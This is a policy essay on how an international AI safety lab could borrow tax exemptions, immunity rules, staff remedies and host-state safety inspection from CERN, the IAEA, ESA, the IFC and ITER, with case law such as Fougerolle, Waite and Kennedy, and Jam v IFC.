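An internal tax can be much lower than a national one. The scale in the Official Journal of the European Communities (1968) exempted the first 803 Belgian francs of taxable pay. The rate was 8 per cent from there up to 14,178 francs, 10 per cent up to 19,528, and 12.5 per cent up to 22,380, with higher rates beyond that. An official with taxable pay of 20,000 francs owed 1,664 francs, or 8.3 per cent.

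Each February or March, CERN sends staff a certificate showing their taxable amount for the previous year and the tax CERN collected, according to its *Internal tax annual certificate / Individual annual statement*. Staff who live in France must file a French tax return, but they leave out their CERN pay, tick a box, add a standard note about the internal tax and send in the certificate. Swiss staff who live in Switzerland do much the same, according to CERN. Foreign staff who live there usually don't file a return unless they have another link to the Swiss tax system, such as a house, a second income or a working spouse.

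CERN's *Taxation in Switzerland* (2008) dates the exemption for Swiss staff to the start of the internal tax. But Switzerland has not joined the protocol, and Article 17 covers only foreigners, so the exemption seems to have some other legal basis. An AI lab would do better to have the exemption for the host state's own citizens written into its agreement.

When Sweden joined the protocol in 2020, it entered a reservation that exempts the CERN pay of Swedish citizens and residents only as far as Swedish tax law provides, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. CERN's 2016 rules entitle employees to a refund of any direct tax that a member state levies on their CERN pay. If Sweden did tax a CERN employee, the refund would come from the common budget, so Sweden would in effect collect revenue from the other members.

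### Austria's terms for the IAEA

Section 38(d) of Austria's agreement with the IAEA exempts from tax the salaries, emoluments and indemnities that the agency pays its officials, whether or not the agency levies an internal tax. The exemption covers all staff except locally recruited workers on hourly rates. Section 48(c) limits many of the privileges of Austrian citizens but expressly preserves this one, so an Austrian and a Brazilian in the same job both pay no Austrian tax on their IAEA salaries.

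Section 38(e) also exempts officials from any Austrian tax on income from sources outside Austria, such as rent from a flat in Lisbon or dividends from foreign shares. Austrian citizens are not guaranteed this second exemption.

For AI researchers, the second exemption could be worth more than the first. Suppose a researcher leaves an American AI company for a Vienna lab whose agreement has the same terms, then sells her shares in the company at a gain of €4 million. If the tax on such gains were 25 per cent, section 38(e) could save her €1 million, although Austria might dispute whether a gain on shares counts as foreign income. The lab would probably want her to sell, since it would be testing her former employer's models. But it could ask for a narrower clause that exempted only gains from sales it required, so that other foreign income, such as the rent from Lisbon, would remain taxable.

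### Pensions and social insurance

The exemption mostly ends at retirement. In the 1955 letters, Switzerland kept the right to tax annuities and pensions. But it exempted compensation for illness and accidents, and "payments by the pension funds", presumably lump sums, since the clause would otherwise contradict itself. The 2004 protocol does not oblige states to exempt pensions either. Switzerland and France now tax CERN pensioners under their ordinary rules, and also tax the unemployment benefits that CERN pays to former staff.

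Host-state tax on pensions fits poorly with the argument about equality of states. CERN pensions come from a fund to which CERN and its staff contribute, so part of the money came from the member states. When a pensioner retires near Geneva, a host state collects tax on it. In 2007, CERN also stopped deducting pension contributions when it calculates the internal tax, so nominally CERN taxes money going into the fund and the host state taxes money coming out. But CERN adjusted the tax scale at the same time, and take-home pay did not change.

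The IAEA's agreement is less clear about pensions. The tax exemption in Section 38(d) covers pay for services "past or present", which could include a pension, but only if the IAEA itself pays it. A pension paid by a separate fund might not qualify.

Social insurance contributions have their own rules because governments do not always treat them as taxes. Article 21 of the CERN agreement with Switzerland exempts CERN from compulsory contributions to general schemes such as unemployment and accident insurance. In return, CERN must try to arrange Swiss cover for staff it does not protect equally well. The 2004 protocol also exempts employees from contributions if CERN gives them equivalent protection. CERN runs its own health insurance and pension fund, and deducts the staff's share from their pay.

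Austria cannot require IAEA officials, even Austrian ones, to join its social insurance system, but it must admit them if the agency does not cover them and requests it. This option might suit an AI lab with a few hundred people on three-year contracts better than running its own pension fund, as CERN does. A small fund is expensive to run, and a researcher who leaves after three years may care more about an unbroken national insurance record than about a pension from the lab.

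### Exempt pay and a spouse's tax bill

Income tax rates usually rise with income, so a state can exempt a salary and still count it when setting the rate on a household's other income. Tax lawyers call this "exemption with progression".

Suppose an official has an exempt salary of €100,000 and her husband earns €50,000 at a local firm. The country taxes couples jointly, at 10 per cent on the first €50,000 and 30 per cent on anything above it. If the tax office ignores her salary, the couple owes €5,000. With progression, the office works out the tax on the full €150,000, which is €35,000, or 23.3 per cent. It then applies that rate to his €50,000, and the bill rises to €11,667. Her salary remains exempt, but the couple pays €6,667 more.

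European Patent Office staff pay an internal tax. The Office's rules also expressly allow progression, which means that member states can take exempt salaries into account when they tax income from other sources. IPPT's *Article 16* reproduces the clause. The Netherlands has applied a similar clause to staff at a European space research centre, according to *International Organizations and Their Officials* (1993). Dutch authorities counted the salary before internal tax, the household and dependant allowances, and the employer's share of health insurance when they set the tax bracket for both spouses.

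A treaty's wording may rule out progression without mentioning it. In the *Humblet* case of 1960, the European Court of Justice rejected Belgium's attempt to count a European official's exempt pay when setting the tax rate on other income. The treaty exempted officials from "any tax on salaries", which the Court read as covering charges that depended even indirectly on the salary. Article 17 of the Swiss agreement has nearly the same words, "tout impôt sur les traitements et émoluments", but the Court's reading does not bind Switzerland. The CERN protocol only exempts salaries "from national income tax". An AI lab's agreement should state in one sentence whether exempt pay counts toward the rate on other income, because many of the people it hoped to recruit would have working spouses.

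### What the exemption saves

If an employer wants to give someone take-home pay of N, and the average rate of income tax (the tax divided by the whole salary) is t, it must pay a gross salary of N/(1−t). For take-home pay of €100,000 at an average rate of 35 per cent, the gross salary is about €153,800. An organisation whose salaries are exempt from income tax can provide the same take-home pay for €100,000.

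An internal tax changes the payslip but need not change the cost:

| Arrangement | Gross pay | Tax to the host | Tax to the lab | Take-home pay | Final cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National tax at 35% | €153,846 | €53,846 | – | €100,000 | €153,846 |
| Exempt, no internal tax | €100,000 | – | – | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Exempt, internal tax at 10% | €111,111 | – | €11,111 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
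| Exempt, internal tax at 35% | €153,846 | – | €53,846 | €100,000 | €100,000 |

In the last two rows, the lab pays the tax to itself. If it fixed gross pay at €100,000 instead of fixing take-home pay, and charged an internal tax of 10 per cent, the employee would take home €90,000 and the lab would save €10,000. CERN seems to set take-home pay, since it advertises salaries net of tax and left net salaries unchanged when it revised the scale in 2007.

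The table also shows that a lab can use the €53,846 saving to pay market take-home salaries on a smaller budget or to offer staff more on the same budget, but it cannot use the full amount for both.

### American citizens

The United States taxes its citizens on their income wherever they live, and a host agreement cannot change that. An American at CERN pays no Swiss or French tax on her salary but may owe American tax. American law exempts pay earned abroad up to a limit, which was $85,700 in 2007 and is higher now, so a junior researcher might owe little, while a senior researcher could owe a substantial amount.

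The United Nations refunds the income tax that American staff pay on their UN salaries. It takes a "staff assessment" from the gross salary of staff of every nationality, but Americans cannot deduct this on a US tax return. The UN says the refunds are meant to leave them where they would have been if their official pay had not been taxed. Its *Payment of 2025 income taxes* (2026) gave staff in the United States until 3 March to apply and those elsewhere until 1 April. According to a staff guide, *taxation on salary and allowance*, the UN also refunds the employer's part of the social security and Medicare charges that Americans owe on their UN pay.

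The IAEA and the United States signed a tax reimbursement agreement in Vienna on 5 April 1989 (United Nations, *Tax Reimbursement Agreement*, 1998). Under such agreements, the organisation normally refunds employees the US tax on their salaries and the United States refunds the organisation, so that the other members do not end up paying US taxes.

CERN's 2016 rules cover only taxes levied by its member and associate member states. The United States is neither, so an American employee appears to have to pay any US tax on her salary herself. CERN's guidance for French residents refers Americans and US green card holders to the local tax office or the American consular authorities instead of advising them.

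An AI lab would have to deal with US tax on its American staff early, because so much of the field works in the United States. Suppose it pays a German and an American €200,000 each, and the American owes €30,000 in US tax. Under CERN's rule, she takes home €170,000 for the same work. Under the United Nations' rule, the lab refunds her €30,000, or more if the refund is itself taxable. Refunding fifty such employees would transfer at least €1.5 million a year from the lab's members to the US Treasury. An agreement for the United States to reimburse the lab would solve the problem, but the country would have little reason to sign one if it had not joined the lab.

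### How far the exemption closes the pay gap

CERN's *Pay, Benefits, and Support* lists minimum starting salaries, net of tax, of 8,285 Swiss francs a month at grade 5 and 10,845 at grade 7. A research fellow with a doctorate and three to six years' experience gets 7,326. These come to about 99,400, 130,100 and 87,900 francs a year. An employee taxed at an average rate of 35 per cent would need to earn about 153,000, 200,200 and 135,200 francs before tax to take home the same amounts.

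A grade 7 recruit from abroad with a spouse and two children would get 16,404 francs a year in family allowances. An international indemnity, at the 12 per cent rate in the 2016 rules, would add about 15,600. Her salary and allowances would total roughly 162,000 francs, equivalent to a taxed salary of about 250,000, although she would still pay her share of pension and health insurance.

Frontier AI companies can pay far more than an international lab, often partly in shares. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers are rare, and no public employer could match them even with a tax exemption. A better test of the exemption is how much it narrows the pay gap across a range of company salaries.

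The table below assumes that the lab spends 130,000 francs on a researcher's salary, close to CERN's grade 7 minimum, and that income tax averages 35 per cent for everyone. The researcher would take home 84,500 francs if the host taxed her pay and 130,000 if it did not.

| Company's gross salary (francs) | Take-home pay at the company | Gap if the host taxes lab pay | Gap if lab pay is exempt | Share of gap closed |
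|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 130,000 | 45,500 | 0 | 100% |
| 260,000 | 169,000 | 84,500 | 39,000 | 54% |
| 520,000 | 338,000 | 253,500 | 208,000 | 18% |
| 1,300,000 | 845,000 | 760,500 | 715,000 | 6% |

If the company pays k times as much as the lab and both salaries would otherwise be taxed at rate t, the exemption closes a share t/((1−t)(k−1)) of the gap in take-home pay. Higher tax rates on large salaries would help the lab slightly. If the company researcher on 1.3 million francs paid 45 per cent, the exemption would close about 7 per cent of the gap instead of 6.

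The tax exemption could make a lab competitive with universities, public agencies and many ordinary technology firms, but it would do little against a company that paid four or ten times as much. Some researchers would accept lower pay for public work, or for access to models from several companies, though tax relief would not be their main reason.

Closing the rest of the gap would require the members to approve much higher pay than CERN's. For budget estimates, CERN puts the average cost of a grade 10 employee, the highest grade listed, at €36,300 a month, or about €436,000 a year, including pension and health insurance. CERN's Council reviews pay every five years to check that CERN can recruit and keep the staff it needs, and the review can compare CERN's pay with industry's. An AI lab's council could use the same procedure and reach a very different figure.

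The exemption would be worth more to the lab if its members decided to pay high salaries. To give fifty senior researchers 338,000 francs each after tax, the lab would spend 16.9 million francs a year with an exemption and 26 million without one. Without the exemption, the difference of 9.1 million francs would go to the host state in tax.

### Is tax-free pay fair?

An engineer at CERN and an engineer at a Geneva hospital may earn similar salaries and use the same tax-funded services, but only the hospital engineer pays Swiss income tax on that salary. An exempt salary can also make a comfortable household look poor on its tax return. In September 2026, CERN added a warning to its guidance for French residents that staff must not use their low taxable income to claim the "energy cheque", a French subsidy for poorer households.

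Hosts can recover some of the cost through fees. CERN's 2016 rules mention registration fees that public schools in Switzerland and France charge certain staff "by virtue of their fiscal status". CERN refunds those fees, so its other member states help pay for the schools.

The usual defence of the exemption is fairness among the members. According to *International Organizations and Their Officials*, an Advocate-General at the European Court of Justice made a similar argument in a 1974 case about death duty, saying that the tax would put international funds into a national treasury. The Court did not accept this argument for death duty, but it is a good argument for salaries, where the transfer would happen every month.

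The rationale for the exemption is a reason for the host not to receive the tax, but not a reason for an employee to be better off than her neighbour. Whether she is better off depends on how the lab sets take-home pay. If the lab used the exemption to match ordinary local take-home pay at lower cost, its members would get the benefit and the neighbour would have little to complain about. If it used the exemption to pay more, it would have to justify the difference as the cost of recruiting people from abroad. An internal tax does not settle whether employees end up better off, because a lab can raise gross pay to offset it.

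The defence is weakest for income that the organisation does not pay. A host that taxes a spouse's salary at the household's full rate, or the rent an official receives from a foreign flat, takes nothing from the members' contributions. An AI lab could therefore accept progression, as in the Patent Office's model, and give up a clause like section 38(e) without adding to its salary bill, though it might lose a few recruits with large shareholdings or well-paid spouses.

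## What courts and arbitrators have decided

In the *CERN Official Taxation Case* (1982), the Administrative Tribunal of Geneva considered how far the Swiss salary exemption reaches. A foreign CERN official, identified only as K, rented a flat at a reduced price in a building that the canton had helped pay for. Geneva charged K a surtax under its law on subsidised housing, and K claimed immunity as a CERN official.

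The tribunal rejected the claim for two reasons. First, the exemption in Article 17 covers only an official's pay, whereas a diplomat's exemption is wider. Second, even a wider exemption would have existed only for the sake of K's work, and K would have had a duty to waive it because the surtax did not interfere with that work.

The second reason could cause trouble for an organisation if other courts adopted it. Headquarters agreements normally let the organisation decide whether to waive a privilege, but the Geneva judges decided for themselves that the privilege served no purpose in K's case. A judge who followed them might rule that an AI evaluator did not need immunity for a particular report. However, the first reason was enough to decide the case, and a ruling about a rent surcharge is a weak precedent for more sensitive matters.

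Germany and EMBL also disagreed about tax, and arbitrators issued their award on 29 June 1990. The published abstract of the *European Molecular Biology Laboratory Arbitration* lists the issues but doesn't report how the arbitrators decided them. One issue was whether EMBL's "official activities" include only those directly connected to its specific objects, or everything that tends to promote those objects. Others were whether customary international law or EMBL's own agreements set the extent of its tax and customs exemptions, and whether the headquarters agreement limited the Director-General's privileges.

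An AI safety lab could have the same argument over activities that support its research. Suppose it runs a guest house and charges visiting evaluators to stay there. The guest house would qualify under the broader reading because it helps the lab attract visitors. Under the narrower one, the host state could tax it like a hotel, because renting out rooms is not safety testing. Drafters could avoid the dispute by naming guest houses, canteens and training courses in the definition.

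### The CERN tunnel and absolute immunity

Absolute immunity bars every lawsuit against an organisation unless it consents. Limited (or restrictive) immunity covers public functions but not commercial dealings, so a supplier could sue over an unpaid bill. The difference mattered to the companies that dug CERN's 27-kilometre tunnel.

In February 1983, CERN hired a consortium of five companies, Groupement Fougerolle, to build the ring-shaped tunnel for a particle collider. About three-quarters of the tunnel lay under France and the rest under Switzerland. The contract allowed 48 months, but difficulties arose from the start. In May 1986 the consortium began arbitration, claiming 430 million Swiss francs as a fair increase in the price. In December 1991 the arbitrators awarded it about a tenth of that, 44.6 million francs plus interest, for the cost of speeding up the work. The consortium asked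 Switzerland's highest court to annul the award.

In *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN* (1992), the Swiss Federal Tribunal held the appeal inadmissible because CERN had absolute immunity, so it never considered whether 44.6 million francs was the right sum. In the full judgment, published as *CERN's jurisdictional immunity despite arbitration clause*, the judges gave two main reasons for not limiting an organisation's immunity as they would a state's. An organisation's immunity comes from a treaty rather than from general international law, and an organisation has no territory.

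An international organization's lack of territory is also an argument against giving it absolute immunity. A builder with a claim against France can sue in a French court, but CERN has no territory or courts of its own, so absolute immunity leaves a claimant worse off than a state's immunity would.

The court held that CERN had not waived its immunity by agreeing to the arbitration clause in the consortium's contract. A state, by contrast, can lose its immunity in Switzerland by agreeing to arbitration. In a more recent case, which Hirsch (2025) summarises in *Rétrospective en arbitrage*, the same court held that a state must have agreed in writing before judges can treat it as having waived immunity.

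CERN designed its arbitration clause to keep national judges out. Each dispute goes to three arbitrators, and if the parties cannot agree on the third, the president of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, appoints one. The award is final, probably for CERN as well, since the Swiss Federal Tribunal doubted that it could have heard an appeal by the organisation. The clause gives the arbitrators three months from the third arbitrator's appointment, unless the parties agree to extend the time, but the tunnel case took five and a half years from request to award.

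### The subcontractors' claims

The first arbitrators rejected the part of the claim that covered subcontracted work because the consortium's subcontractors had no contract with CERN. They added that this part also lacked supporting documents. The consortium then took over the subcontractors' claims and began a second arbitration in 1993. In 1997, the new arbitrators held that CERN's arbitration clause covered only disputes under CERN's own contracts.

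But Article 24 of CERN's agreement with Switzerland also covers other private-law disputes. A majority of the second panel thought CERN could choose the method but would breach the article if it flatly refused to deal with the claims.

CERN refused in March 1998. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Eiffage S.A., et autres c. Suisse* (2009), the consortium then asked the Swiss foreign ministry to make CERN respond. The ministry took two years to reply that it saw no flagrant denial of justice. On appeal, the Swiss government blamed the consortium's tactics, because the consortium had already paid the subcontractors' bills and could have claimed the money as its own cost in the first arbitration.

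In 2009, 26 years after the consortium signed its contract, the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected its complaint against Switzerland. The judges agreed that the consortium's bad tactics had caused its problem. They also held that outsiders could not rely on Article 24 of the agreement, because only Switzerland and CERN were parties to it, and that any challenge to the immunity itself should have been brought soon after the 1992 judgment.

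The criticism of the consortium's tactics is fair, since these were large companies with lawyers. It would not have helped a subcontractor whose main contractor had gone bankrupt without paying. That subcontractor would have had no arbitration clause and no right to enforce Article 24, and the only government able to act for it had shown little interest in doing so. (CERN's expansion also led to litigation in France over land, reported in *Girod de l'Ain and Others* (2021).)

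### Reasonable alternative means of redress

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 of the convention gives people a right to take civil disputes to a court. Immunity restricts that right, and the leading case on when a state may allow this is the European Court's *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999).

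Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy were British programmers who began work in 1977 at the European Space Agency's (ESA) operations centre in Darmstadt. ESA never employed them directly. A British company supplied them at first, then a series of other firms, including companies the two men had set up themselves. When one of these firms ended the arrangement in 1990, they sued ESA in a German labour court, arguing that they had become ESA employees under a German law on temporary workers.

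ESA claimed immunity, and the men lost in three labour courts. They also asked ESA's Council to waive the immunity, but it refused in December 1992. They filed their complaint in Strasbourg against Germany because its courts had refused to hear their claims.

Under the Court's test, the restriction must have a legitimate aim, be proportionate to that aim, and not destroy the essence of the right. The judges found the aim legitimate because immunity protects organisations from interference by individual governments. On proportionality, they said "a material factor" was whether the men had "reasonable alternative means to protect effectively their rights".

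The Court found that the men had two alternatives to suing ESA in national courts. They could go to ESA's independent Appeals Board for staff disputes, which could decide for itself whether they counted as staff, or they could sue the firms that had supplied them. The Court therefore unanimously found no breach. It added that proportionality could not require an organisation to litigate in national courts over employment conditions set by national labour law.

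The result was less obvious than it looks from the unanimous vote. The European Commission of Human Rights had examined the case first and split 17 to 15 in Germany's favour. According to one dissenting opinion, available from the legal database Lexploria, ESA's procedures did not satisfy Article 6. That doubt is reasonable, because the Appeals Board was for staff and ESA offered arbitration for written contracts, but the two men had neither a staff post nor a written contract with ESA. Nobody knew whether the board would have accepted their case, and the Court did not require Germany to show that it would.

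The test still gives a European host a reason to insist on proper complaints procedures. If an AI lab had none, a claimant could sue the host, arguing that it had breached the convention by granting immunity. But a court could uphold immunity even when no good alternative exists, because the availability of one is only "a material factor". The test applies only to states that have joined the convention, so a lab in Singapore or Canada would need equivalent safeguards in its own treaty.

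### Limited immunity in American courts

In the United States, a general law, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, gives organisations that the president designates the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost absolute immunity in 1945, but the State Department adopted a more limited form in 1952, and Congress wrote it into law in 1976. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether organisations' immunity had narrowed as well.

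The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India, with environmental conditions attached. An internal IFC audit criticised the IFC's supervision and found that the borrower had broken the conditions. Local farmers, fishermen and a village sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters, over pollution of their air, land and water.

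The IFC argued that organisations have immunity for a different reason from states, which is to prevent one member's courts from second-guessing decisions that all the members made together. The justices held, by seven votes to one, that the act's wording was clear enough to settle the matter, and that "same" immunity meant the immunity that governments have today. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the act's purpose pointed the other way, because when it was passed the United States had just promised broad immunity to several new organisations in their founding agreements. Perkins and Pei noted in *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019) that the ruling overturned decades of precedent.

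The villagers still lost in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Under American law, a claimant can sue a government over commercial activity only if the case is based on that activity and has a sufficient connection with the United States. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), the court found that the core of the complaint lay in India, where the plant had operated and the harm had occurred. The IFC's decisions in Washington were not enough for the suit to proceed. On 25 April 2022, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2022).

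An AI lab with an American office could be more exposed to lawsuits than the IFC. An activity is legally commercial if private parties do the same type of thing, and private firms already test AI models for developers. If the lab tested models under contract in San Francisco and a dispute arose there, both the activity and the core of the complaint might be in the United States.

The Supreme Court also noted that the 1945 act sets only a default. An organisation's founding treaty can provide more protection, as those of the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund do. The IFC's charter does not grant absolute immunity. If the United States joined an international AI lab, the lab's founding treaty should therefore specify its level of immunity.

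A 2025 ruling shows why a treaty is safer than a statute. Victims of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and their families sued UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, in New York, alleging that it had knowingly helped Hamas. The Biden administration supported UNRWA's immunity, but on 24 April 2025 the Trump administration withdrew that support and argued that an American court should hear the claims. A US judge still dismissed the lawsuit (Stempel, 2025, *US judge dismisses lawsuit accusing UN agency aiding Hamas attack Israel*).

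Judge Analisa Torres dismissed the case anyway. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration's Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case*, she found that the UN's convention on privileges and immunities clearly covered UNRWA as a subsidiary organ of the UN, and gave little weight to either administration's view. She also refused to create an exception to immunity for the plaintiffs' allegations that the most basic rules of international law had been violated.

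The government also argued that UNRWA could not currently qualify under the 1945 act because President Trump had withdrawn its funding. The judge did not need to decide that point, according to Debevoise's *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025). An organisation that relied only on the act would have needed a ruling on it. The act also lets the president limit or withdraw an organisation's privileges, so an AI lab that angered the White House with a critical report could lose its protection without a vote in Congress.

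### Does immunity leave people without a court?

The main objection to immunity is that it lets an organisation harm people and then decide whether to answer for it. Critics also make this argument about organisations other than science laboratories. In *The Need to Reject Interpol’s Privileges and Immunities Agreement*, Bromund, Magri and Grossman (2026) argue that the proposed agreement would make it easier for autocratic governments to persecute people who have fled abroad.

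Defenders of immunity reply that organisations offer other remedies in place of national courts. Staff can go to an administrative tribunal, contractors have arbitration clauses, the organisation can waive its immunity, and insurance can pay people who suffer accidental harm.

The ILO Administrative Tribunal hears employment complaints from the staff of many international organisations, including CERN, EMBL and the IAEA. It can cancel a dismissal or award compensation, and the organisation does not choose the judges for each case. A new lab could accept the tribunal's jurisdiction instead of setting up its own. People who work at an organisation without being on its staff, as Waite and Kennedy did at ESA, have a weaker position than staff. An AI lab that borrowed evaluators from companies would have many such workers.

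Arbitration also gives contractors a remedy, although they cannot appeal. The tunnel consortium won 44.6 million francs from CERN, which was immune from suit in Swiss courts. The consortium might have preferred to go before a judge, but it had accepted CERN's terms when it bid for the work.

Waiver is much less dependable because the organisation itself decides whether to waive its immunity. ESA's Council had a duty to do so when immunity would impede justice and a waiver would not harm the agency's interests. A council can easily cite the second condition to refuse. Waite and Kennedy asked the German and British governments to press for a waiver, but Germany referred them to ESA's Appeals Board and Britain did not answer.

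Published rulings probably make organisations look more stubborn than they are. When an organisation waives its immunity or pays a claim, no judge has to rule on immunity, so the case leaves little public record. Arbitration is usually private too, and the details of the tunnel awards became public largely because the consortium kept going to court. An organisation may also settle the claims it expects to lose and fight the ones where its immunity is secure. The rulings show what can happen to someone whom an organisation chooses not to pay, but not what share of injured people get compensation.

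Immunity is hardest to defend when the claimants are outsiders. Neither the subcontractors' claims nor the Indian villagers' case against the IFC received a full hearing, even though the IFC had only limited immunity. Insurance helps only if someone can establish that the organisation is liable, or if the insurer agrees to pay without a ruling.

### A dismissed whistleblower

Suppose an evaluator at an AI safety lab finds that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks. The Director-General, under pressure from the host government, leaves the finding out of the report to member states. The evaluator tells a regulator in another country, and the lab dismisses her for breach of confidentiality.

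If the lab had CERN's immunity, the host state's labour court would decline to hear a claim from a whistleblower on its staff. In Europe she could argue that this denied her access to a court, but the lab would point to its staff tribunal, and after *Waite and Kennedy* that would probably be enough to defeat her argument. The tribunal would mainly apply the lab's own staff rules, so she could not count on the host state's whistleblower law. If the staff rules banned all disclosures to outsiders, she could lose there too.

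A whistleblower who won her case might still not get her job back. ESA's Appeals Board can cancel an unlawful decision, but it may award money instead if the agency argues that cancelling would cause major difficulties. A lab could easily make that argument about someone who had disclosed secret test results. Compensation would be a poor substitute if she wanted to keep working on the problem.

She might also face prosecution in the host state for revealing secrets. Her immunity would cover only acts done on duty, and a court might decide that contacting a foreign regulator was not such an act. If the lab copied CERN's rule on who waives staff immunity, the Director-General she had accused could decide whether to waive hers and allow the police to charge her.

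Better staff rules could fix much of this. They should let employees report serious dangers to the council and to named authorities in every member state, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. When the Director-General is involved in a dispute, the council should decide whether to waive immunity. The tribunal should be able to examine secret files in a closed hearing, since otherwise the lab could win by withholding evidence.

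A company that has lent an evaluator to the lab might recall her at the lab's request and give her other work. She could sue the company in a national court, but it might not have broken her contract. To use the staff tribunal instead, she would have to persuade it that she was really an employee of the lab.

### A leaked model

Suppose a lab employee leaves a storage server unprotected and hackers copy an unreleased model. The developer that had lent the model to the lab loses its lead over competitors. Criminals then use the model to shut down a payments firm that has never dealt with the lab.

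The developer has a contract with the lab, presumably with an arbitration clause, so it is in much the same position as the tunnel consortium. It can claim damages, but the arbitrators might find it hard to value a lost lead, and the developer could not appeal if they awarded a tenth of what it asked for. Before lending the model, it could negotiate fixed damages for a leak or ask the lab to insure against one.

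The payments firm has no contract with the lab, and so no arbitration clause. Under terms like CERN's, the lab should provide some way to settle the claim, but only the host state could insist on it. Switzerland did not insist for the subcontractors. The lab could also refuse to respond to the claim, as CERN did.

In Strasbourg, the payments firm would have a better case than the consortium had, because the judges stressed that the consortium had freely accepted CERN's terms, and the payments firm had accepted none. The host would probably reply that the firm could sue the criminals or the developer, much as Waite and Kennedy could sue the companies that had supplied them. That reply would be weak if nobody could identify the criminals and the developer had done nothing wrong. But a victory would be against the host state and could take a decade, and the lab would owe nothing.

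Insurance might pay some of the loss. If the lab had €50 million of cover and the attack cost businesses €400 million, the businesses would recover at most 12.5 cents per euro lost. They would also need a way to make the insurer pay. The headquarters agreement could let them sue the insurer directly in the host state's ordinary courts, since an insurance company has no immunity.

A second safeguard would be an arbitration panel open to anyone harmed by the lab's carelessness. If the lab refused to appoint an arbitrator, an outside authority would appoint one. The lab's members might fear that companies would use the panel to punish the lab for unfavourable test results. The agreement could prevent this by allowing claims over accidents and poor security, such as a developer's losses from a leak, but not over the lab's safety findings, such as a conclusion that the developer's model is dangerous.

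## How national safety rules apply inside protected premises

Host states usually send in inspectors to prevent accidents, but inviolability keeps them out of an international organisation's premises unless the organisation consents. CERN handles this by writing its own radiation rules, which French and Swiss officials check. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, follows French nuclear safety law. The IAEA can run hazardous laboratories in Austria under safeguards that it and the Austrian authorities agree on.

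### CERN writes the rules and its hosts check them

CERN's accelerators give off radiation and make some of their own parts radioactive. CERN previously had two agreements with France on these risks, from 1972 and 2000, and one with Switzerland from 1993, so different rules applied to the French and Swiss parts of the same machine. In a paper for its Council, CERN (2010) proposed a single agreement with both countries, whose safety regulators had helped to draft it. The parties signed it on 15 November 2010, and it took effect on 16 September 2011, according to the official German translation, the Swiss Federal Council's *Abkommen zwischen dem Schweizerischen Bundesrat, der Regierung der Französischen Republik* (2011).

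CERN has primary responsibility for safety under this agreement. It submits its rules to the French nuclear regulator and the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health, which certify them if their guarantees are equivalent to those in national regulations. The two authorities must take CERN's operating needs into account, so CERN can use a different method from a French power station if it is as safe. The French regulator, ASNR, describes CERN as "not directly subject" to either country's regulations, but obliged to follow best practice.

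The same authorities inspect the site, although the agreement calls their inspections "visits". They propose dates and topics, which the three parties settle at one of their twice-yearly meetings. They can bring their own experts, and extra visits are possible "if circumstances so dictate". French and Swiss officials made two joint visits in 2024, according to ASN, and two in 2025, according to its successor, ASNR.

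CERN must report any significant event immediately, using the International Nuclear Event Scale, which grades incidents by severity. Each year it sends the authorities a safety report and an inventory of its radioactive waste. It also passes on staff radiation readings for the national registers. For a new machine, CERN must give the authorities an impact study and a preliminary safety file at the design stage, then a full safety file before the machine starts. It needs national permits to import or export radioactive material, but not to move it around its own site.

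The agreement is less clear about what happens when CERN disagrees with an inspector. The English draft requires CERN to "respond to" the authorities' observations and requests, while the German translation requires it to comply with them ("kommt nach"). A reasoned refusal would therefore satisfy the English wording but not the German. The parties signed only a French version. No clause expressly requires CERN to wait for certification before it starts a machine.

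If talks fail, the dispute goes to the President of the CERN Council, who can try to mediate or refer it to the Council. As a last resort, a single arbitrator decides it under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, so neither host state can impose its own reading of the agreement.

In an emergency, France and Switzerland can still rely on the security clauses in their older agreements with CERN. Article 10 of the 2010 agreement confirms that the measures they take may include "requesting CERN to suspend the operation of its Facilities". A request is weaker than an order, but CERN would find it hard to refuse because it depends on the same two governments to dispose of its radioactive waste.

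### ITER accepted French nuclear law

ITER's members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Their reactor will use large quantities of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Article 14 of the founding treaty, published in the European Commission's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), obliges ITER to observe the host state's laws on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing. The article also covers public and occupational health, the environment and "protection from acts of malevolence", such as sabotage. ITER applies its own rules on other matters, according to its *Rules and regulations*. It has had a headquarters agreement with France, including privileges and immunities, since April 2008, but it still needs French permission to build and run its reactor.

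The French regulator authorised the project in 2012 after reviewing the design. It also set "hold points", which are steps that ITER may not take until it has shown that its work so far is safe. One dates from November 2013 and concerns the vacuum vessel, the metal chamber that will surround the plasma. Before welding the vessel's first two sections together, which is effectively irreversible, ITER had to show that the concrete slab under the building was strong enough and that the shielding would protect people from radiation.

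ITER expected to pass this hold point on 1 February 2022. On 25 January, the regulator refused to release it, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator*. Perrier (2022), ITER's head of safety and quality, explained in *Tokamak assembly hold point* that the regulator wanted more modelling of the load on the slab, a better explanation of the radiation maps, and further analysis of the welding, because the edges of two sections did not match exactly. Perrier wrote at the time that the refusal had not delayed assembly.

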